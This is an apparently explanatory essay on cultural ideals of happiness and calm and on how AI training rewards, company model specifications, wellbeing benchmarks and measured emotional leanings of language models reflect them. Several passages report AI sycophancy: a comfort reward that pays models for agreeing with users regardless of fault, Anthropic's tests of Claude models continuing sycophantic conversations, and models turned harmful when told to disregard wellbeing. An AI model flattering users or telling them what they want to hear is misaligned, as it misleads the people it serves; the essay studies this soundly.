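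Krys and colleagues attribute high ideals for life satisfaction to an easy environment. The Gulf Stream gives northwestern Europe mild winters, and the region has had relatively few infectious diseases and natural disasters. They argue that societies with fewer threats to survival were freer to care about happiness. Ideal satisfaction did correlate with all three advantages, but modern surveys can't show what happened over centuries. Neighboring countries also share languages, religions and institutions, so the 66 countries are not fully independent observations.

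The paper also looks for harms. Countries with higher ideals tended to have more alcohol use (a correlation above .40) and more drug use (about .30), but these links faded once the researchers controlled for how WEIRD the countries were. The link with bipolar disorder weakened but remained. Differences in how often doctors diagnose the disorder might explain some of this link.

The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from these results, a mistake called the ecological fallacy. A country can have both high ideals and heavy drinking even if the people there with the highest ideals never drink. Similarly, an app could not infer from a user's Japanese address that the user wants only moderate happiness.

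The wording of the question also limits the study. What people expect of a perfect person may differ from what they want for themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that some answers may reflect a sense of duty. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) instead asked people about their own ideal lives. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*, people in every culture the team studied wanted, on average, about 70% to 80% of the possible happiness, pleasure, freedom and intelligence. Ideals were lower in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, which the team attributed to holism, an outlook that includes dialectical thinking.

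The two projects rank some countries differently. Australians had relatively high ideals in Hornsey's study but came near the bottom in Krys's. Indonesia was among the four highest of 27 countries in Hornsey's second survey but in the lowest quarter in Krys's. Both projects found that most people don't want the maximum, so that conclusion is fairly secure, but the country rankings are much less so.

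Neither project measured whether people wanted their satisfaction to be exciting or calm. A developer could therefore follow this research by setting a lower target for happiness and still make the arousal assumption.

### Harmony, family and flourishing

Some newer scales measure what older ones leave out. Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida published the Interdependent Happiness Scale in 2015, based on Japanese ideas of happiness. Its nine items cover getting along with others, living an ordinary life much like other people's, and being free of major worries. One item describes living a stable life, even if it is quite average. Tom would probably score well on the items about stability and worry, but his fortnight alone would do little to raise his score on those about making other people happy.

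In *Happiness around the world* (2020), Gardiner, Lee and colleagues tested a Japanese happiness scale and an American one in 63 countries. The items on the American scale were more consistent with one another in countries that were more WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), while those on the Japanese scale were about equally consistent whether or not a country was WEIRD. Both scales were least reliable in Africa and the Middle East, so using them together does not produce a universal measure.

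The Association for Psychological Science reports that in Japan, interdependent happiness was linked to lower activity in genes that promote inflammation, while happiness based on personal pleasure was not. The link doesn't show that one kind of happiness causes better health, since people who get along with their families may also eat and sleep better.

Researchers can also measure harmony directly. The OECD's *Cross-cutting experimental module and question banks* (2025) lists several Gallup questions, such as how often the different aspects of a person's life are in balance and how often the person is in harmony with those around them. It also includes the Harmony in Life Scale, which has five statements, including "I am in harmony" and "I fit in well with my surroundings". When Kjell and colleagues introduced that scale in 2016, they found that people associated harmony with words such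 as "peace" and "balance", and satisfaction with words such as "money" and "work". The OECD doesn't yet recommend any single question on harmony, because there has been too little testing.

Gallup's results suggest that calm is not distinctively Eastern. The OECD reports that people all over the world experience and value calm, and that no one region stands out. When Gallup asked people whether they would rather live an exciting life or a calm one, a large majority chose calm. That question forces a choice between two things many people want, and "calm" may sound more attractive in some languages than in others. But calm also ranked above excitement in all three main groups in the affect valuation data, which came from a different questionnaire. A developer can therefore justify including calm in a wellbeing objective without knowing a user's culture. There is less evidence about balance,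 though the OECD considers it relevant everywhere.

Questions about family wellbeing have a similar history. New Zealand's statistical office first asked Māori people how well their *whānau* (extended family) was doing, and later put a version of the question to the whole population. The answers were closely related to life satisfaction but depended less on a person's own health and income. The question is useful for other groups too. In an American study in which people chose between aspects of wellbeing, their family's wellbeing ranked among the most important. If a chatbot diverted a mourner from phoning a grieving sister, a question about the family might detect the harm.

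The OECD also suggests asking people how compassionate, forgiving or generous they felt yesterday, questions it adapted from Bhutan's national happiness survey. Someone who sat with a grieving friend might score low on happiness that day but high on compassion.

The Global Flourishing Study is the largest study to measure wellbeing this broadly. Researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities are following more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories for several years. Their main measure has twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. One of the character questions is about being able to give up some happiness now for more later, so accepting discomfort can raise a person's score.

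In the first results, published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest. The order is very different from that of the *World Happiness Report*, where the Nordic countries usually lead. Some of the difference arises because the questions cover meaning and relationships, on which many poorer countries do well. Response style may explain some of Japan's low score. Because the study returns to the same people, it will help researchers find out whether, for example, a sense of meaning comes before better health or after it.

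### Two people on six scales

Suppose that during Tom's fortnight of fishing, Ruth ran a food stall at a music festival. She was busy, cheerful and short of sleep. On a typical day, she would rate herself 9 out of 10 for happy, 3 for calm, 4 for worried and 1 for sad. Tom would rate himself 7 for happy, 9 for calm, 2 for worried and 2 for sad.

If happiness is the only pleasant feeling measured, Ruth's balance is 9 minus 2.5 (the average of 4 and 1), or 6.5, and Tom's is 7 minus 2, or 5. If calm is also measured, Ruth's pleasant feelings average 6 and her balance falls to 3.5, while Tom's average 8 and his balance rises to 6. Adding one question reverses their order. The table gives plausible scores for both of them on the other scales.

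| Measure | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| PANAS positive scale (10 to 50) | 24 | 44 |
| Gallup's positive experiences (0 to 100) | 60 | 80 |
| Happiness minus unpleasant feelings | 5 | 6.5 |
| Happiness and calm minus unpleasant feelings | 6 | 3.5 |
| WHO-5 (0 to 100) | 68 | 64 |
| Harmony in Life Scale, three-item version (3 to 21) | 18 | 8 |

Suppose an app persuades Tom to spend a few days helping at the stall. His PANAS score rises from 24 to 34. He is as happy as before, and no more worried or sad, but his calm falls from 9 to 5, so his balance drops from 6 to 4 on the version that includes calm. A developer using PANAS would conclude that the app had helped him, while one using that balance score would conclude that it had made him worse off. Whether it helped him depends partly on whether he wanted a livelier holiday, and none of the six scales includes a question about that.

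## What AI systems are trained and told to aim for

Some developers directly use a score for how a person feels as the reward when training an AI system. The largest AI companies publish documents about how their models should treat people and train the models toward those documents less directly. Either method can build in the arousal assumption (that lively pleasant feelings are best) or the discomfort assumption (that unpleasant feelings should end as soon as possible). A system's written aim can also conflict with its reward.

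### A reward based on a simulated person's feelings

In *RLVER* ("reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards"), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained a small language model to comfort people. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and rewarded the model for how a simulated person felt. Training takes thousands of conversations, so a second language model plays that person.

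For each conversation, the simulator gets a personality, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen attentively. After each reply from the model in training, the simulator does three things:

1. It works out how this person would feel about the reply and writes down the person's private thoughts.
2. It raises or lowers an emotion score between 0 and 100.
3. It writes the person's next message to fit the new score.

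The conversation stops when the person gets what they wanted, when the score falls to zero, or after about ten turns. The reward is

r = e_T / 100,

where e_T is the emotion score after the last turn.

Because only the last score counts, a conversation can earn a high reward even if it makes the person feel worse for a while. Suppose a mourner starts at 50. One chatbot asks about her father's last days, and her score goes to 35, then 60, then 85. Another distracts her, and her score goes to 70, then 80, and stays there. The first conversation earns a reward of 0.85 and the second earns 0.80. If the reward were the average score over the three turns, the distracting conversation would earn more, about 0.77 against 0.60. Rewarding the final score therefore allows relief to be delayed, but only until the end of the chat.

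Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing. They compared two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, both of which make replies that earned high rewards more likely. They also compared models that replied directly with models that had to write out their thoughts first. The table shows the test results, along with those of one of Google's leading models of mid-2025 for comparison.

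| Model | Average final score | Conversations with the top score | Conversations ending below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, thoughts first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, thoughts first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% |

Training barely changed the best model's score on a standard mathematics test, which went from 77.8 to 76.6, but it changed the model's style much more. The untrained model mostly offered structured solutions, while the trained one praised people more and tried harder to understand what was behind their words. It seldom gave advice, but its advice got better. Replies containing advice lowered the emotion score by about four points on average early in training and raised it by the end.

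### What the emotion score measures

Wang and colleagues tell the simulator that the emotion score combines feeling with participation, and shows whether the person enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. Their instructions for writing the background stories give "calm and relaxed" as an example of how someone with a high score talks, and excitement, irritability and despair as examples for a low score. "Excitement" here presumably means agitation. RLVER therefore doesn't make the arousal assumption, and if anything it favors calm. But the score also favors people who want to keep talking, so a user who felt peaceful and ready for bed might score lower than one who was enjoying the chat.

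It is harder to say whether RLVER makes the discomfort assumption. The model in training has instructions to "improve your friend's mood" or become closer to them, which comes close to assuming this. But the reward depends on what the simulated person wanted. In 64 of the training scenarios, the person wants deep empathy rather than simple comfort, and in 63 they want someone to listen. In another 132, they want critical analysis of what went wrong or help to reflect on their own part in it, and a good answer to either might be painful to hear. A painful conversation can therefore score well if the person wanted it.

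The instructions don't specify how to score a mourner who is glad of the company but still sad. The simulator should give a high score to someone who enjoys the conversation, but a high score should also indicate generally positive feelings, so the simulator could reasonably give the mourner 90 or 50. If it tends toward 50, training will teach the model to cheer people up even when they only wanted company.

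The score also doesn't measure whether a reply is true. In 66 of the training scenarios, the person believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. A model that agrees will earn a high reward whether or not the person was at fault. Because the reward stops at the last turn, it can't reflect what happens afterward, such as whether a mourner slept that night or phoned her sister.

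The simulator also does not use anything like the research on ideal affect. Wang and colleagues' personality template covers name, age, gender, occupation, habits, hobbies and speaking style, but not how the person would ideally like to feel. Two simulated mourners with the same hidden intention would differ in how much sadness they could accept only if the simulator happened to generate that difference.

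Wang and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score through explicit reasoning about the person and the conversation. Anyone can read that reasoning, but the score can't be checked against a right answer, as it could in mathematics, because the invented person has no feelings. The researchers cite earlier work in which such scores correlated strongly with a questionnaire about the quality of helping relationships. This supports using the score to measure empathy during a conversation, but not how people fare afterwards.

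The same language model, DeepSeek-V3, usually simulated the person in both training and testing, so part of the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. Language models also graded the trained models' empathy and insight, so none of these results shows that a real person felt better.

Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding simulator, in which the simulated person revealed less about their feelings and responded well only to replies that addressed their goal. It responded well to 33% of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the ordinary version. Training with it produced worse results. The model that wrote out its reasoning scored 66.4 on the standard test, compared with 79.2 after training with the ordinary version, and it scored lower even when tested on the demanding simulator (44.7 against 59.6). A developer who went by these scores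 would train on the simulator that is easier to please, which may respond well to general encouragement even when it misses the point. Many real people are more like the demanding simulator, since people in most countries show less distress than they feel.

### Rewarding improvement and limiting distress

A developer might try to improve on RLVER by rewarding the change in someone's feelings instead of the final level. Within a single conversation, this wouldn't change which reply scores highest. If a mourner starts at 30, replies that take her to 60 and 80 earn 30 and 50 instead of 60 and 80, so the second reply still scores higher. The choice of reward matters when a system can choose whom to help or when. It would then earn the most by approaching people at their lowest, because they have the most room to improve.

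PopTherapy, a phone app that Paredes and colleagues at Microsoft Research described in 2014, used a reward of this kind. The app suggested short activities for coping with stress, each with a prompt and a link to a popular website. It learned which ones to suggest from how far users' ratings of their stress fell afterwards. This objective relies on the discomfort assumption, because it always counts less stress as better and the app measures stress straight after the activity. It doesn't rely on the arousal assumption, because a joke and a breathing exercise get the same reward if they reduce stress equally. The objective seems reasonable for someone who is anxious about nothing in particular, but if someone is anxious about an exam they haven't revised for, it rewards a funny video more than an hour of revision that keeps them tense.

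Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective for apps that support people with conditions such as depression or addiction. They have not tested it in an experiment. Its reward has three parts:

R = w_eng × engagement + w_emo × emotional alignment − w_safety × (1 if the action breaks a safety rule, otherwise 0).

Engagement includes how much a person uses the app or keeps to a plan. Emotional alignment is how well an action suits the person's emotional state, and the three weights (w) set how much each part counts. Suppose the app can either invite a grieving user to a lively group walk or send a quiet message asking how they are. The walk scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for alignment, while the message scores 0.4 and 0.8. If both weights are 0.5, the message scores higher overall, at 0.60 to the walk's 0.55.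 If engagement has a weight of 0.7 and alignment 0.3, the walk scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.52. A developer who raised the engagement weight to improve usage figures could make the app livelier without deciding that lively feelings are best.

Keerthana and Gupta also set a limit on harm. Each action can have a cost, for example for upsetting the user, and the expected total cost must stay below a threshold, d. During training, a number called λ acts as the price of that cost and changes at each step:

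new λ = old λ + η × (estimated cost − d),

where η is a small step size. If the estimated cost is 12, the limit is 10 and η is 0.1, the price rises by 0.2, which pushes the system toward gentler actions. If the cost falls below the limit, the price falls too.

Unlike a reward for reducing distress, a limit gives the system no reason to reduce distress further once the expected distress is below the limit. This leaves the system free to have a sad conversation that does some good. But the limit applies to an average, so a system could meet it while upsetting one user badly if it hardly upset a hundred others.

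Whether the system reflects either assumption about good feeling depends on which actions developers count as suiting a sad person, not on the formula itself. Keerthana and Gupta leave that choice open. The system reflects both assumptions if developers count only cheerful activities, but need not reflect either if they also count sitting with someone's sadness.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

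OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganized it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Happiness and good mood are not among them. OpenAI uses "human agency" to mean that a model should leave people better able to understand their situation and make their own choices. It uses "care" to mean that a model should consider the situation of anyone its work affects, respect social and professional norms, and work reliably.

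The basic aim is to be faithful to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version that describes two ways this could go wrong: a model that optimizes for immediate approval will fail people when they most need its help, and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own.

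OpenAI says the model should help people reflect but leave the decision to them. The model can point out that someone may later regret sending an angry email, or that a choice that seems harder now may serve their deeper commitments better. It must not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

A mourner who asks for jokes on the evening after the funeral should therefore get them, perhaps with a mention that her sister might like a call. A Buddhist teacher might object that the jokes encourage a habit of escaping pain. Under the Spec, the model could raise that objection but could not withhold the jokes because of it.

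Under the previous edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model responding to distress should help people feel heard and explore what they are going through, rather than concentrate on "fixing" the problem. It should also avoid unrealistic reassurance. In one example, a person mentions suicide, and OpenAI classes a reply about the importance of being positive as a violation. In another, someone feels a little lonely tonight, and the recommended reply offers to talk about it or about something else, then asks what would help most. The person chooses whether to stay with the loneliness or turn away from it, so the guidance doesn't assume that either is better.

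The 2025 edition gives its rules different levels of authority. The guidance on mental health is a default that a user or an app developer can explicitly override. The rule against undermining people's relationships with other people has the highest level, so nobody using the model can override it. Within the firmer rules, a company could therefore build an always upbeat companion on OpenAI's models, but it couldn't have the companion persuade a mourner to stop talking to her friends.

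In the 2026 revision, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. That should help people who want a quieter or livelier tone than average. The model could also adapt to whatever pleases them, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it is not supposed to tell people what it thinks they want to hear. She adds that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with its balance.

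Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but regrets that OpenAI dropped "kindness" and "love humanity" along with the style guidance, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The angry email arguably has an obvious answer. A harder case would be a man who has asked for jokes every night since his wife died eight months ago.

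### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In the new constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse doing so on reflection. If someone relies on it for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it.

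Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than many people hold themselves to, and rules out even white lies. Its constitution for Claude gives the example of someone whose pet died of an illness that could have been treated if caught in time, and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't simply reply that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared.

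The constitution's advice here treats grief as a measure of how much someone mattered, as Martha Nussbaum's account does, rather than as a fault to correct. It also doesn't favor excitement over calm. It does assume that honesty justifies some loss of comfort. Most users probably agree, though a newly bereaved owner might prefer a kind lie.

Both companies say much more about how a model should treat people than about how people should end up feeling. This leaves room for differences between users, but it also means that training determines much of what a model treats as a good way to feel. Two models could both aim to support someone's long-term flourishing while one associates flourishing with being energetic and sociable and the other with being serene.

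### Benchmarks for wellbeing

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. Several groups have built benchmarks that measure whether models treat people well. Developers can use them to compare finished models and can also train models to score well on them.

Building Humane Technology, an organization that promotes technology designed around people's wellbeing, released HumaneBench in November 2025. It has 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. A panel of AI models grades each reply against eight principles, which include putting long-term wellbeing first, respecting people's attention, giving them meaningful choices, strengthening their abilities, encouraging healthy relationships and being honest. No principle is about making people feel good, so a reply that leaves someone uncomfortable can get the top score.

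The group tested 15 models with their usual settings, with instructions to follow the principles, and with instructions to disregard wellbeing. All of them improved when told to follow the principles, but an instruction to disregard wellbeing was enough to make about two thirds of them actively harmful.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo released in July 2025, is closer to the broad wellbeing surveys. Its 1,229 questions cover character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven area scores (the seventh root of their product). This penalizes a weak area more than an ordinary average does, so excellent answers about happiness can't fully make up for poor ones about meaning. A model with 80 in six areas and 20 in the seventh would have an ordinary average of about 71 but a geometric mean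 of about 66. The best of the first 28 models scored 72 out of 100, below the 90 that Gloo set as its standard.

Including seven areas makes the benchmark less likely to reward cheerfulness alone. The choice of areas also reflects a view of what a good life contains. Faith is one of the seven, which will seem right to many religious people and odd to many others. In both benchmarks, graders read a model's answers and judge whether they would be good for people, so neither benchmark measures whether anyone is flourishing.

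### How a written aim becomes a reward

To train a model to follow a document, a company has to turn the document into judgments about particular replies. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the principles in its constitution to critique and revise its own answers during training, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely solely on human feedback. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic rewards replies it judges appropriate, based on people's stated preferences and its own ideas about Claude's character.

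The "long-term" part of the aim is easily lost in training. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the mourner, one warm and funny and the other asking what her father was like. The rater isn't in mourning, spends a minute on the pair and never learns how the woman felt the next week. At most, the rater can judge which reply looks better for her in the long run. If the funny reply is more fun to read, some raters will choose it, and the reward will slightly reflect the arousal assumption even though nobody wrote it down. The same could happen if a language model did the rating, since it would judge from the same two replies.

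Such choices can matter a great deal, as Anthropic's tests of three models in late 2025 show. The company defines sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear, which makes them feel good in the moment, instead of what is true or would really benefit them. It had the newer models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5.

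Anthropic attributes the gap to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and it reduced this tendency in Opus. So models from one company, with the same stated aim of reducing sycophancy, differed almost fourfold on the same test. The test was deliberately hard, because models treat the earlier replies as their own and tend to stay consistent with them. All three models did much better than an earlier one on other sycophancy tests.

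Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A written aim is good evidence of what a company is trying to do, and outsiders can hold the company to it. But to learn whether a model reflects the arousal or the discomfort assumption, researchers must examine the reward, if the company publishes it, or test the finished model.

### The funeral case in numbers

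A small model of the evening after the funeral shows how much depends on the choice of objective. It places feelings on the map of valence and arousal, with both running from −1 to 1. A chatbot has three ways to respond, and each leaves the mourner at a different point:

- Cheering up leaves the mourner at (0.4, 0.5), pleasant and fairly lively.
- Soothing leads to (0.3, −0.4), pleasant and quiet.
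- Keeping company in grief leads to (−0.2, −0.3), a little sad and quiet.

These numbers are invented for illustration. A chatbot that maximizes valence picks the highest of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, so it cheers everyone up. Its rule doesn't mention arousal and so relies only on the discomfort assumption, but the result is the same as if it relied on both. The choice also depends on a difference of 0.1. If soothing led to a valence of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the chatbot would soothe everyone, including people who wanted to laugh.

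Another chatbot might try to bring each person as close as possible to how they want to feel tonight. If the person's ideal is (v*, a*) and a reply leads to (v, a), the distance between them is

√((v − v*)² + (a − a*)²).

Suppose Maya wants to feel lively, with an ideal of (0.5, 0.5), Jonas wants to feel peaceful, at (0.5, −0.5), and Lena wants to stay with her sadness, at (−0.2, −0.3). Jonas's ideal is √(0.1² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.00 from cheering up and √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 from soothing.

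| Person and ideal | Cheering up | Soothing | Keeping company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (0.5, 0.5) | **0.10** | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Jonas (0.5, −0.5) | 1.00 | **0.22** | 0.73 |
| Lena (−0.2, −0.3) | 1.00 | 0.51 | **0.00** |

The best reply is now different for each of them. The valence-maximizing chatbot cheers Jonas up instead of soothing him, which makes his mood 0.1 more pleasant but leaves him more than four times as far from how he wants to feel.

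The results don't depend much on treating valence and arousal as equally important. Jonas's best reply would change only if a squared difference in valence counted at least 33 times as much as one in arousal, and the best replies for Maya and Lena would never change.

If the chatbot has no information about which of the three it is talking to and treats them as equally likely, its best reply is soothing, with an average distance of 0.55, compared with 0.60 for keeping company and 0.70 for cheering up. Soothing is best only for Jonas, but it is nobody's worst option. If the chatbot had each person's ideal, the average distance would fall to 0.11, so learning a person's ideal helps far more than choosing the right default.

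The model assumes that each reply affects everyone the same way, but a joke about the dead man might delight Maya and wound Lena. It leaves out guilt, gratitude and relief, which valence and arousal alone can't distinguish. It also treats overshooting an ideal as a failure, so if Lena unexpectedly felt peaceful, the chatbot would count that as a loss, although she might be glad of it.

Matching someone's ideal can also be the wrong aim. A person with severe depression may think they deserve to feel terrible, and someone who wants to feel furious with a neighbor may act on that anger. Ideals can also change during a conversation. Lena may want to stay sad at eight o'clock and be ready to laugh by ten. The distances don't measure honesty or the effects on other people, so a chatbot could get a perfect score by telling Maya a comforting lie while her sister sat alone.

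## The emotional leanings of language models

The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish don't specify whether a model should lead people toward excitement or calm, so its replies depend on whatever leanings it picked up in training. Researchers have tested models for these leanings by giving them questionnaires written for people, having them name the emotion in a scene, and scoring the tone of their writing. These methods can give different results for the same model.

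### The ideal-affect questionnaire

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the ideal-affect questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. They told each model to imagine being a person and to rate how often it would want to have each feeling in an ideal world. Each model answered 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

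ERNIE rated excitement higher than GPT-4o did, averaging 4.65 out of 5 compared with 4.00. The opposite would be expected if models took on the culture of their makers. ERNIE also rated calm higher. Asking in English rather than Chinese raised both ratings, excitement from 4.12 to 4.52 and calm from 4.72 to 4.93. If the language of the question brought out a culture, English should have raised excitement and lowered calm. When ERNIE answered in English, it gave calm the maximum in all 100 runs.

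These averages are far above those of any human group in the pooled survey data. But the models rated calm above excitement by 0.4 points in English and 0.6 in Chinese, close to the human difference of 0.4. The questionnaire results are therefore no evidence of the arousal assumption. When the models described their "ideal state" in their own words, they also used more calm words than excited ones. GPT-4o averaged only 0.06 excited words per answer, compared with 1.88 for ERNIE.

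The two models differ in ideal excitement by d = 1.85. This figure isn't comparable to the gaps between human groups, because it is scaled by the variation among repeated runs of the same two models. Those runs vary little, so even a small gap in points produces a large d.

### Smiles and pictures

Hu and colleagues also showed the models pairs of faces and asked which face in each pair they would rather be. ERNIE chose the bigger smile 78% of the time and GPT-4o did so 60% of the time, which was again the reverse of the expected pattern.

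Researchers asked an American image model, DALL-E 3, and a Chinese one, iRAG-1.0, to imagine being human and draw a situation in which they had achieved an important goal. DALL-E 3 produced 113 excited pictures and 2 calm ones, while iRAG-1.0 produced 79 excited and 41 calm. When the researchers asked for a failure instead, DALL-E 3 drew 25 scenes of high-arousal distress and iRAG-1.0 drew 9.

The contrast between pictures and words is hard to interpret because GPT-4o and ERNIE answered the questionnaire, while different systems drew the pictures. Two other AI models classified the pictures, and nobody checked their classifications against human judgment. Still, someone who asks DALL-E 3 to illustrate success will almost always get a picture that shows excitement, regardless of GPT-4o's questionnaire answers.

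### A uniformly positive assistant?

Hu and colleagues attribute the questionnaire results to training on human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They argue that this training gives models the persona of a cheerful, helpful assistant that rates every pleasant feeling highly, and that this persona hides any cultural differences the models learned earlier. This "service persona camouflage", as they call it, would explain why ratings of excitement and calm rose together and why some answers never varied.

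The study did not test that cause, which would require giving the same questionnaire to a model before and after the training. GPT-4o also fits the account poorly, since an assistant with a relentlessly positive persona would probably mention excitement when describing its ideal state. High ratings could also have simpler explanations. The researchers used only one wording, and a question about an ideal world invites extreme answers. Models may also give extreme ratings whatever the subject. *Affective connotations according to LLMs* (Combs, Dametto and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of words' emotional associations with those of GPT-4o and two other models, in English, French and German. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human ones but tended to be too extreme.

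Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a different method to compare a model before and after training. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They extracted a pattern for each emotion, such as "gloomy" or "enthusiastic", from the model's internal activity on those stories. They then measured how active each pattern was just before the model replied to a user. An active pattern affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

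Most of the model's emotional profile stayed similar after post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. But post-training weakened high-arousal patterns, both pleasant (playful, exuberant, enthusiastic) and unpleasant (spiteful), and strengthened quiet, unpleasant ones such as sad, brooding and gloomy. In one test, a user had withdrawn from family and said the model was the only one who really listened. The earlier version said it was honored by the user's trust before raising a concern, while the post-trained version opened with the concern.

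This is nearly the opposite of a uniformly cheerful persona. Post-training includes more than human feedback, and Anthropic's methods differ from Baidu's, so ERNIE may still have become more cheerful in training. But becoming an assistant doesn't have to make a model more excitable. A calm model isn't necessarily better, either. When Sofroniew and colleagues artificially strengthened the happy, loving or calm patterns, the model more often told people what they wanted to hear, and it became harsher when they weakened them.

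### Naming the emotion in a scene

A model may also lean toward some feelings when it judges what other people feel. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a benchmark that tests whether models recognize that people in different cultures react differently to the same event. It has 1,566 scenes in each of seven languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili), for a total of 10,962 items. In one scene, you finish your urgent work early and secretly play games at your desk. Japanese speakers said you would feel embarrassed, while speakers of the other six languages said you would feel amused.

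The researchers built it in four main steps:

1. A language model turned facts about customs and social norms into short scenes, each with a question about how someone feels. Another model removed words that gave the emotion away.
2. Three models guessed the emotion in each language, choosing from 14. The researchers kept scenes where the guesses differed between languages.
3. They translated the scenes, and native speakers checked the translations.
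4. At least five native speakers of each language labelled every item, and the majority answer became the correct one. If there was no majority, two more people voted.

The researchers then tested 17 models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 47% on text scenes and 41% on scenes with a picture. Random guessing would score 7%.

To measure the models' leanings, the researchers divided the emotions into four groups by valence and arousal. A model's bias toward a group is the percentage of scenes it places there minus the percentage people place there. For example, if people put 20% of scenes among the pleasant high-arousal emotions and a model puts 34% there, its bias is 14 points. Most models overused high-arousal emotions and underused low-arousal ones. On text scenes, GPT-4o had a bias of 14.2 points toward pleasant high-arousal emotions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a bias of 10.6 points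 toward unpleasant high-arousal ones.

The table shows how often each model chose an emotion on text scenes, divided by how often people did. A value of 2 means the model chose it twice as often as people did.

| Emotion | GPT-4o | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 2.26 | 1.07 |
| Happiness | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| Contentment | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Relief | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Anger | 0.98 | 2.80 |
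| Fear | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| Sadness | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| Embarrassment | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Part of the bias comes from how Dai and colleagues grouped the emotions. They count happiness as high in arousal, whereas affect valuation researchers place it midway between excitement and calm. Their counts imply that happiness accounts for about two thirds of GPT-4o's bias toward pleasant high-arousal emotions. They also count embarrassment as low in arousal, although people who are blushing are rarely calm. All 17 models chose embarrassment too rarely for text scenes, where it was the second most common human answer. A model that labels an embarrassing scene as frightening therefore appears to lean toward high arousal, when it has actually failed to recognize embarrassment.

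The evidence about contentment is stronger, because contentment is clearly both pleasant and quiet. All 15 models that could process pictures chose it too rarely on the picture scenes, and 15 of the 17 did so on text.

Claude's leaning toward unpleasant emotions is less consistent. On scenes with pictures, its figures imply a bias of about 11 points toward pleasant high-arousal emotions and only about 4 toward unpleasant ones. The choice of scenes may also matter, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet was one of the three models whose guesses decided which scenes to keep, and CEDAR deliberately leaves out scenes that the models interpreted the same way in every language. The models' biases were close to zero on English items and varied much more in Arabic and Swahili, so an English speaker describing an ordinary bad day may see little of this bias.

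### Misreading a feeling and wanting to produce it

CEDAR tests which emotions a model attributes to people, while the arousal assumption concerns which emotions a system encourages. A model that overestimates the excitement in a scene won't necessarily encourage excitement in its users. Overestimating arousal can even lead a system to try to lower it. For example, a chatbot that mistakes a mourner's quiet sadness for panic might offer breathing exercises to someone who is already calm.

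The two Claude studies, both of Sonnet 4.5, illustrate why the emotions a model identifies in text and those it expresses in its own replies can't be inferred from each other. The model identified anger in CEDAR's text scenes nearly three times as often as people did, but its training had weakened high-arousal patterns, both pleasant and unpleasant, in its own replies.

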